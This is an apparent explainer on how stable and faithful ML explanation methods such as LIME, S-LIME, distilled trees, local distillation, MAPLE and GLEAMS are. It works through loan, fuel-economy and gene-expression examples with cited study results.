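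Stability also depends on the teacher and the size of the neighbourhood. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for a continuous version of LIME, the ratio can't exceed the teacher's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the generated inputs. Doubling the spread halves the limit but makes the explanation less local. The limit doesn't cover variation from redrawing the generated inputs, which occurs even when the input being explained stays the same. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) likewise finds that smoother teachers tend to have more robust explanations, for several methods including SHAP.

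A distilled tree has no refitting problem, but it can introduce jumps that the teacher doesn't have. The tree fitted to the loan model's probabilities splits low-income applicants at a debt of $20,000 and predicts 0.60 below the split and 0.20 above it. For debts of $19,990 and $20,010, the tree's predictions therefore differ by 0.40, while the model returns 0.4002 and 0.3998, a difference of only 0.0004. At an income of $60,000, however, the model does jump, so a tree that changes its explanation there describes the model correctly.

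Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains. They think an engineer debugging a model may want to see every influence on its output, including erratic ones. Someone who also wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs an explanation that focuses on the features the model uses consistently.

A compression student can match its teacher's outputs and still respond differently to small changes in the input. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) distilled language models with 135 million parameters and measured how a small change to the input shifted their next-word probabilities. The correlation between the students' shifts and the teacher's was at most about 0.03. The paper presents these results as only indicative, but they suggest that an analyst shouldn't assume that an explanation of a compression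 student's prediction also holds for the teacher.

### Retraining the teacher

Variation across retrained teachers carries over fully, because both methods describe whichever teacher they query. More queries reduce only the variation caused by redrawing inputs. Suppose a LIME coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.05 across retrained teachers, and redrawing 1,000 inputs adds independent variation with the same standard deviation. The combined standard deviation is 0.071. With 100,000 inputs, the part due to redrawing falls to 0.005, but the combined standard deviation falls only to 0.050.

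Zhou and colleagues applied S-LIME to different teachers trained on the breast cancer data, and found that a support vector machine and a neural network led to different explanations of the same case. They note that even two networks of the same type can rely on different correlations if they start from different random weights. In their view, this doesn't make S-LIME unstable, because an explanation should depend on its teacher.

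Teachers can also differ in ways that don't affect their decisions. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two networks can predict the same class for every input yet have arbitrarily different slopes almost everywhere. For example, two classifiers might both approve an applicant when the score is positive, but one computes the score as x and the other as x³. They always agree, but at x = 0.1 their slopes are 1 and 0.03, so LIME would explain their scores differently. A tree fitted to either classifier's decisions would split at zero.

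A distilled tree can also change when a local explanation doesn't. If a retrained loan model treats high-income applicants differently but keeps the same rules for low incomes, a narrow LIME explanation for an applicant with a $40,000 income stays the same, while the distilled tree may change. An analyst therefore can't assume that either the tree or the local formula is more sensitive to retraining.

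Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often models that make the same prediction have different explanations. The study made 93,510 comparisons on 24 data sets, mostly using SHAP. In 35.4% of comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Agreement was lowest between different types of model, such as boosted trees and logistic regression. The study reports the same pattern with LIME. The models only had to predict the same class, so some of the disagreement may reflect different scores, as with x and x³. Thackshanaramana also cites Watson and colleagues (2022), who found that explanations by SHAP and a gradient-based method were volatile when only the random seed for training changed.

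The problem is more serious when researchers treat the explanation as a scientific finding. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. Models with strong and weak penalties on large coefficients differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of 100 splits of the data under the strong penalty, and in none under the weak penalty.

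Bensmail also reconstructed a published method for finding cancer-related genes and retrained its model on 20 resamples of the patients. Averaging the 20 explanations gave a list of 50 genes, but even the model that best matched the list had only 23 of them in its own top 50. No gene on the list was in the top 50 of all 20 models. Both this work and Thackshanaramana's are single-author preprints, but their results are consistent with the earlier proof about slopes.

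Whether this variation matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A refused applicant needs an explanation of the model the bank used, so other models it might have trained are irrelevant. A biologist who wants to know which genes matter in cancer can't rely on one trained model, however many times an analyst queries it. The analyst needs to retrain the teacher several times and explain each version using enough inputs that drawing a new sample would barely change the explanation. This requires the training data as well as query access. Averaging the results can hide disagreement between the models, as it did in Bensmail's gene list. Reporting how many of the retrained models ranked each gene highly would show it.

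## Methods that combine a local student with distillation

In *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) fit local formulas to the real outcomes in the training data, with a black-box teacher as a guide, and use those formulas to make the predictions. Two older methods also fall between LIME and distillation. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018) introduced MAPLE in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*. It uses a random forest to determine which real cases count as nearby. In *GLEAMS*, Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024) train one global student that also supplies local explanations.

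| Method | What the student learns from | What counts as nearby | Which model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Teacher's outputs on generated inputs | Similar features | Teacher |
| Local distillation | Real outcomes and one teacher output | Similar teacher predictions | Student |
| MAPLE | Real outcomes, or teacher's outputs on real inputs | Same leaves of a forest | Student, or teacher |
| GLEAMS | Teacher's outputs on evenly spread inputs | Same cell of a tree | Teacher |

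### How local distillation works

Local distillation builds a separate linear formula for each new case:

1. Fit a global lasso, which is one sparse linear formula for all the training data. Divide its cross-validated squared error by the teacher's to get the ratio μ. If μ is 1 or less, use the global formula for every case and stop.
2. Weight each training case by how close the teacher's prediction for it is to the teacher's prediction for the new case.
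3. Add the new case to the data, with the teacher's prediction in place of the unknown outcome.
4. Fit a sparse linear formula to the weighted data. Its output is the prediction.

The first step runs only once. In symbols, the coefficients β for a new case x* minimise

½ Σⱼ Sⱼ(yⱼ − xⱼᵀβ)² + (μ / 2√n)(f(x*) − x*ᵀβ)² + λ Σₖ |βₖ|

Here yⱼ is the real outcome of training case j and f is the teacher. The weights Sⱼ add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(−(f(xⱼ) − f(x*))²/σ²), where σ² is the variance of the teacher's predictions. The effective number of training cases, n, is 1/Σ Sⱼ². The middle term is the anchor, which pulls the formula towards the teacher's prediction for the new case. The last term is the lasso penalty, and cross-validation sets λ once for all cases.

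A training case whose prediction is one standard deviation from the new case's prediction gets 37% of the weight of a case with the same prediction. At two standard deviations, it gets 2%. Because closeness depends on a single number, adding features doesn't leave fewer cases nearby, as it does with LIME's distance weights.

If the teacher learned from the training data, f(xⱼ) must come from a version that did not use case j. The analyst therefore needs the training data and the ability to retrain the teacher, or at least to run it with some cases left out.

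### Fuel economy, benchmarks and genes

Craig and colleagues illustrated the method by predicting the fuel economy of 392 cars from eight features, using 235 cars for training and 157 for testing. The teacher was TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables that reads the training rows each time it predicts. In cross-validation, the global lasso's squared error was 12.81 and the teacher's was 6.31, so μ was 2.03.

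For the typical test car, the effective number of training cars was 141, so the anchor's weight was 2.03/√141, or 0.17, compared with a total of 1 for the real cars. The anchor counted as much as about 24 typical training cars, but real outcomes still made up 85% of the total weight.

On the test cars, the squared error was 10.81 for the global lasso, 5.25 for the teacher and 5.59 for the local formulas. The local formulas achieved 94% of the teacher's improvement over the lasso. The formulas also differed from car to car. The number of cylinders helped predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient. The global lasso left it out.

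The results were similar on 17 benchmark data sets with 159 to 4,177 cases and 5 to 51 features. With TabPFN as the teacher, local distillation was more accurate than the global lasso on all 17. It again achieved a median of 94% of the teacher's improvement, with a range from 72% to 104%. On nearly every data set, using both the weights and the anchor was at least as accurate as using only one or neither.

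In a harder test with far more features than cases, Craig and colleagues predicted the activity of the gene BRCA1 in 536 breast tumours from the activity of 17,322 other genes. The squared error was 0.189 for the global lasso, 0.150 for the teacher and 0.148 for the local formulas. The local formulas beat the global lasso in 96 of 100 random splits of the data.

When the researchers grouped patients with similar formulas, the genes FAM107A and KLF14 each mattered mainly in one group. Both are reported tumour suppressors, and the global lasso gave both a coefficient of zero. For at least one patient, however, the formula rests on an effective number of only 3 training cases, which gives the anchor about 45% of the weight.

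### A transparent prediction is not an explanation of the teacher

Like LIME, local distillation produces a local formula, but this formula replaces the teacher's prediction instead of explaining it. The reader can reproduce the prediction exactly from the coefficients, which meets part of Rudin's demand for models that are interpretable from the start. The black-box teacher still determines which training cases count, and the formula does not explain how. The teacher also has to run for every new case, so the method saves no computing power when making predictions.

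The formula may not describe the teacher at all. In the gene example, the teacher's inputs were only the 500 genes most correlated with BRCA1, while the student could use any of the 17,322 genes, so a local formula could include genes that the teacher never used.

The published results compare accuracy but do not measure fidelity, which is how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's. Given the fuel-economy errors of 5.25 and 5.59, the typical difference between the two models' predictions could be anything from 0.07 to 4.7 miles per gallon.

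Choosing neighbours by predicted outcome can also hide what a feature does. Suppose the true relationship is x², the teacher has learned it exactly, and the training inputs are evenly spread from −1 to 1. The inputs 0.5 and −0.5 both give 0.25, so they count as close neighbours, although the curve rises at one and falls at the other. With an anchor weight of 0.17 and no lasso penalty, the local line at 0.5 predicts 0.22, which is fairly accurate. But its slope is 0.01, whereas the curve's slope there is 1.

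The method also fits a new line for each input. At x = 0.6, it predicts 0.32, about 0.1 more than at x = 0.5, although the line fitted at 0.5 implies almost no change. The coefficient of such a line describes how the feature and the outcome are related among cases with similar predictions. A refused loan applicant should therefore not rely on it to judge what repaying some debt would achieve.

A simulation by Craig and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. The true function was x₁ + x₂ + (2 + x₁ − x₂)x₃, so the slopes for x₁ and x₂ depended on x₃, and the slope for x₃ depended on x₁ − x₂. The fitted coefficients for x₁ and x₂ followed the true slopes well, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.79 in different settings, but the correlations for x₃ were only 0.14 to 0.34. Cases with very different values of x₁ − x₂ can have similar predicted outcomes, so each local fit averaged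 over different slopes for x₃.

### Adding noise instead of redrawing inputs

Local distillation has no pseudo-sample to redraw. With the same data, teacher predictions and cross-validation folds, a repeat gives the same formula. It can still contain features that barely made it in, so Craig and colleagues refit it many times with a little noise:

1. Multiply each row, including the anchor, by the square root of its weight.
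2. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation τ to each weighted outcome.
3. Refit the formula with the same weights and teacher predictions.
4. After, say, 100 refits, record how often each feature was selected.

This is equivalent to adding a random linear term to the objective. The analyst sets τ by raising the noise until the median prediction error is about 5% higher than without noise.

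For one car, the original formula used seven of the eight features. Weight was selected in all 100 refits, but cylinders was selected in only 75 and horsepower in 70. The gene formulas were much less certain. The typical one used 94 genes, of which about 15 appeared in more than 90% of refits. In the simulations, keeping only features selected in more than 90% of refits reduced the average number of wrong features per case from 7–13 to under 2.5, and retained 86% to 95% of the right ones.

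Craig and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If one training outcome changes by Δ, the probability of selecting any given feature changes by at most

(C/τ)(1/√n + L/n^¼) × Δ

C is a constant, and L measures how much the teacher's prediction for the new case can change with one training outcome. L is zero for a teacher that doesn't use the training data. The guarantee assumes that the teacher's prediction varies smoothly with the training outcomes. Boosted trees can violate this assumption, because a small change in one outcome can change which split a tree chooses.

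The bound gives only a rate, and its value can't be calculated because C is unknown. It tightens as n grows if τ is fixed, but the recommended τ is proportional to 1/√n at a given noise setting, which cancels the improvement in the first term. The proof also holds the weights, μ and λ fixed, although a changed outcome could alter all of them.

The noisy refits test whether a formula depends on small changes in the recorded outcomes. They make no new queries, so more queries would not raise horsepower's 70%. Redrawing LIME's pseudo-sample instead tests sensitivity to the generated inputs, and S-LIME reduces that sensitivity by making more queries.

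Resampling the training cases could also test this, but it would change the neighbourhood and often require new teacher predictions for every refit. Keeping the neighbourhood and the teacher's predictions fixed takes less computation and isolates the choice of features, but it leaves out most teacher variability, because a retrained teacher could give the same patient different neighbours.

### MAPLE's forest neighbourhoods

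MAPLE also fits a linear formula to weighted training cases, but the weights come from a random forest. Each tree divides a weight of 1 equally among the training cases in the same leaf as the new case, and MAPLE averages these weights over the trees. Suppose a forest has two trees, and the new case shares a leaf with 4 training cases in one and 10 in the other. A training case in both leaves gets a weight of (1/4 + 1/10)/2, or 0.175.

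MAPLE then ranks features by how much they reduce error when a tree uses them for its first split, keeps as many of the top-ranked features as work best on held-out data, and fits the formula by weighted least squares. An analyst can fit MAPLE to real outcomes to make predictions, or to a black box's outputs to explain them.

Plumb and colleagues tested MAPLE as a predictor and as an explainer on eight data sets. On all but one, its predictions were at least as accurate as those of the random forest it used. To test its explanations, they trained a support vector machine and measured how well each local formula predicted the machine's outputs at random points close to the explained case. MAPLE's average error was lower than LIME's on seven of the eight data sets. On housing prices, the average error was 0.21 for MAPLE and 0.37 for LIME.

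The advantage depended on the size of the neighbourhood. When the test points were two and a half times as widely spread, LIME did significantly better on the three data sets with the most features (70 to 103), and MAPLE did significantly better on four others. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) tested MAPLE, LIME and other methods on thousands of synthetic models whose feature contributions were known. SHAP did best, but all the methods began to fail as the models gained features and interactions.

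As an explainer, MAPLE queries the teacher only on existing rows, so the number of queries does not grow with the number of explanations. However, it gets no information about how the teacher behaves between or beyond those rows. It needs no pseudo-sample, but forests are grown with random choices, so growing a new one can change the weights and the formula. Plumb and colleagues did not measure by how much, but larger forests should reduce this variation.

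An analyst can also use the weights to look for signs of a jump that the formula misses. For a loan applicant with an income of $59,000, trees that split at $60,000 would give weight only to applicants with incomes below $60,000. The neighbourhood would be lopsided, which gives the analyst a reason to check for a threshold nearby.

*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) is a closer forerunner of local distillation. It weights training cases by how often they share a leaf with the new case in a forest of decision trees, then fits a model such as a lasso to the weighted cases. Local distillation replaces the forest with a teacher's predictions, so the analyst can use whichever model is most accurate as the teacher.

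### GLEAMS: one student for every explanation

GLEAMS queries the teacher in advance and builds a single tree with a linear formula in each leaf:

1. Spread points evenly over the full range of every feature, using a Sobol sequence, which leaves fewer gaps and clusters than random draws.
2. Query the teacher once at each point and fit a linear formula to all the outputs.
3. If the formula's R² is below 0.95, split the points in two along the feature where the formula's errors shift most clearly.
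4. Repeat within each part until the fit is good enough or too few points remain.

To explain a case, the analyst finds its cell and reads the coefficients. The cell's boundaries mark where the explanation applies, and its R² measures how well it fits, which LIME's default output leaves unclear. For the loan model, the ideal result would be two cells that meet at an income of $60,000. The first applicant's cell would contain the exact formula, 0.80 minus 0.02 per $1,000 of debt.

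GLEAMS also measures global importance by averaging the size of each feature's coefficient over the cells, weighted by their volume. On the loan model, this would give debt an importance of 0.01 per $1,000 and income zero, because income has no effect within either cell. An auditor who looked only at these scores would miss income, the feature that matters most. The jump is still visible in the tree and in the what-if curves that GLEAMS draws for each feature.

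Visani and colleagues checked whether each method gave larger coefficients to features that changed the teacher's output more within a cell. The table shows the average rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Data set | Boosted trees: LIME | Boosted trees: GLEAMS | Neural network: LIME | Neural network: GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| House sales | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.63 | −0.19 |
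| Parkinson's disease | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

The test favours GLEAMS because it uses GLEAMS's own cells as the neighbourhoods, yet GLEAMS still did worse than LIME on two of the three neural networks. Visani and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of features in those data sets. In a second test, the teachers used only some of the features, and LIME identified more of them than GLEAMS in all six comparisons.

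More points would probably help, but the number of queries grows quickly. In his thesis, Visani sets the number of points to 2^(d + c), where d is the number of features and c is a constant, so each added feature doubles the queries. The experiments list a value of 15, which is probably the exponent and would mean 32,768 queries. At 5,000 queries per explanation, LIME would use more than that after seven explanations. With ten more features and the same constant, GLEAMS would need about 34 million queries. It also assumes that every feature is continuous, which rules out many loan applications.

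An unscrambled Sobol sequence is the same every time, so GLEAMS returns the same tree for the same teacher, ranges and settings. As with a fixed random seed, this does not prove that the splits would hold with different points. An analyst can check by changing the number of points and comparing the resulting cells. Herbinger and colleagues compare trees with equal numbers of leaves by the Rand index, the share of pairs of inputs that both trees put in the same leaf or both put in different leaves. If one loan tree splits on income at $60,000 and another at $58,000, the index is 0.95 for incomes spread evenly from $20,000 to $100,000. The trees group applicants almost identically, but an applicant with an income of $59,000 would get a different explanation from each.
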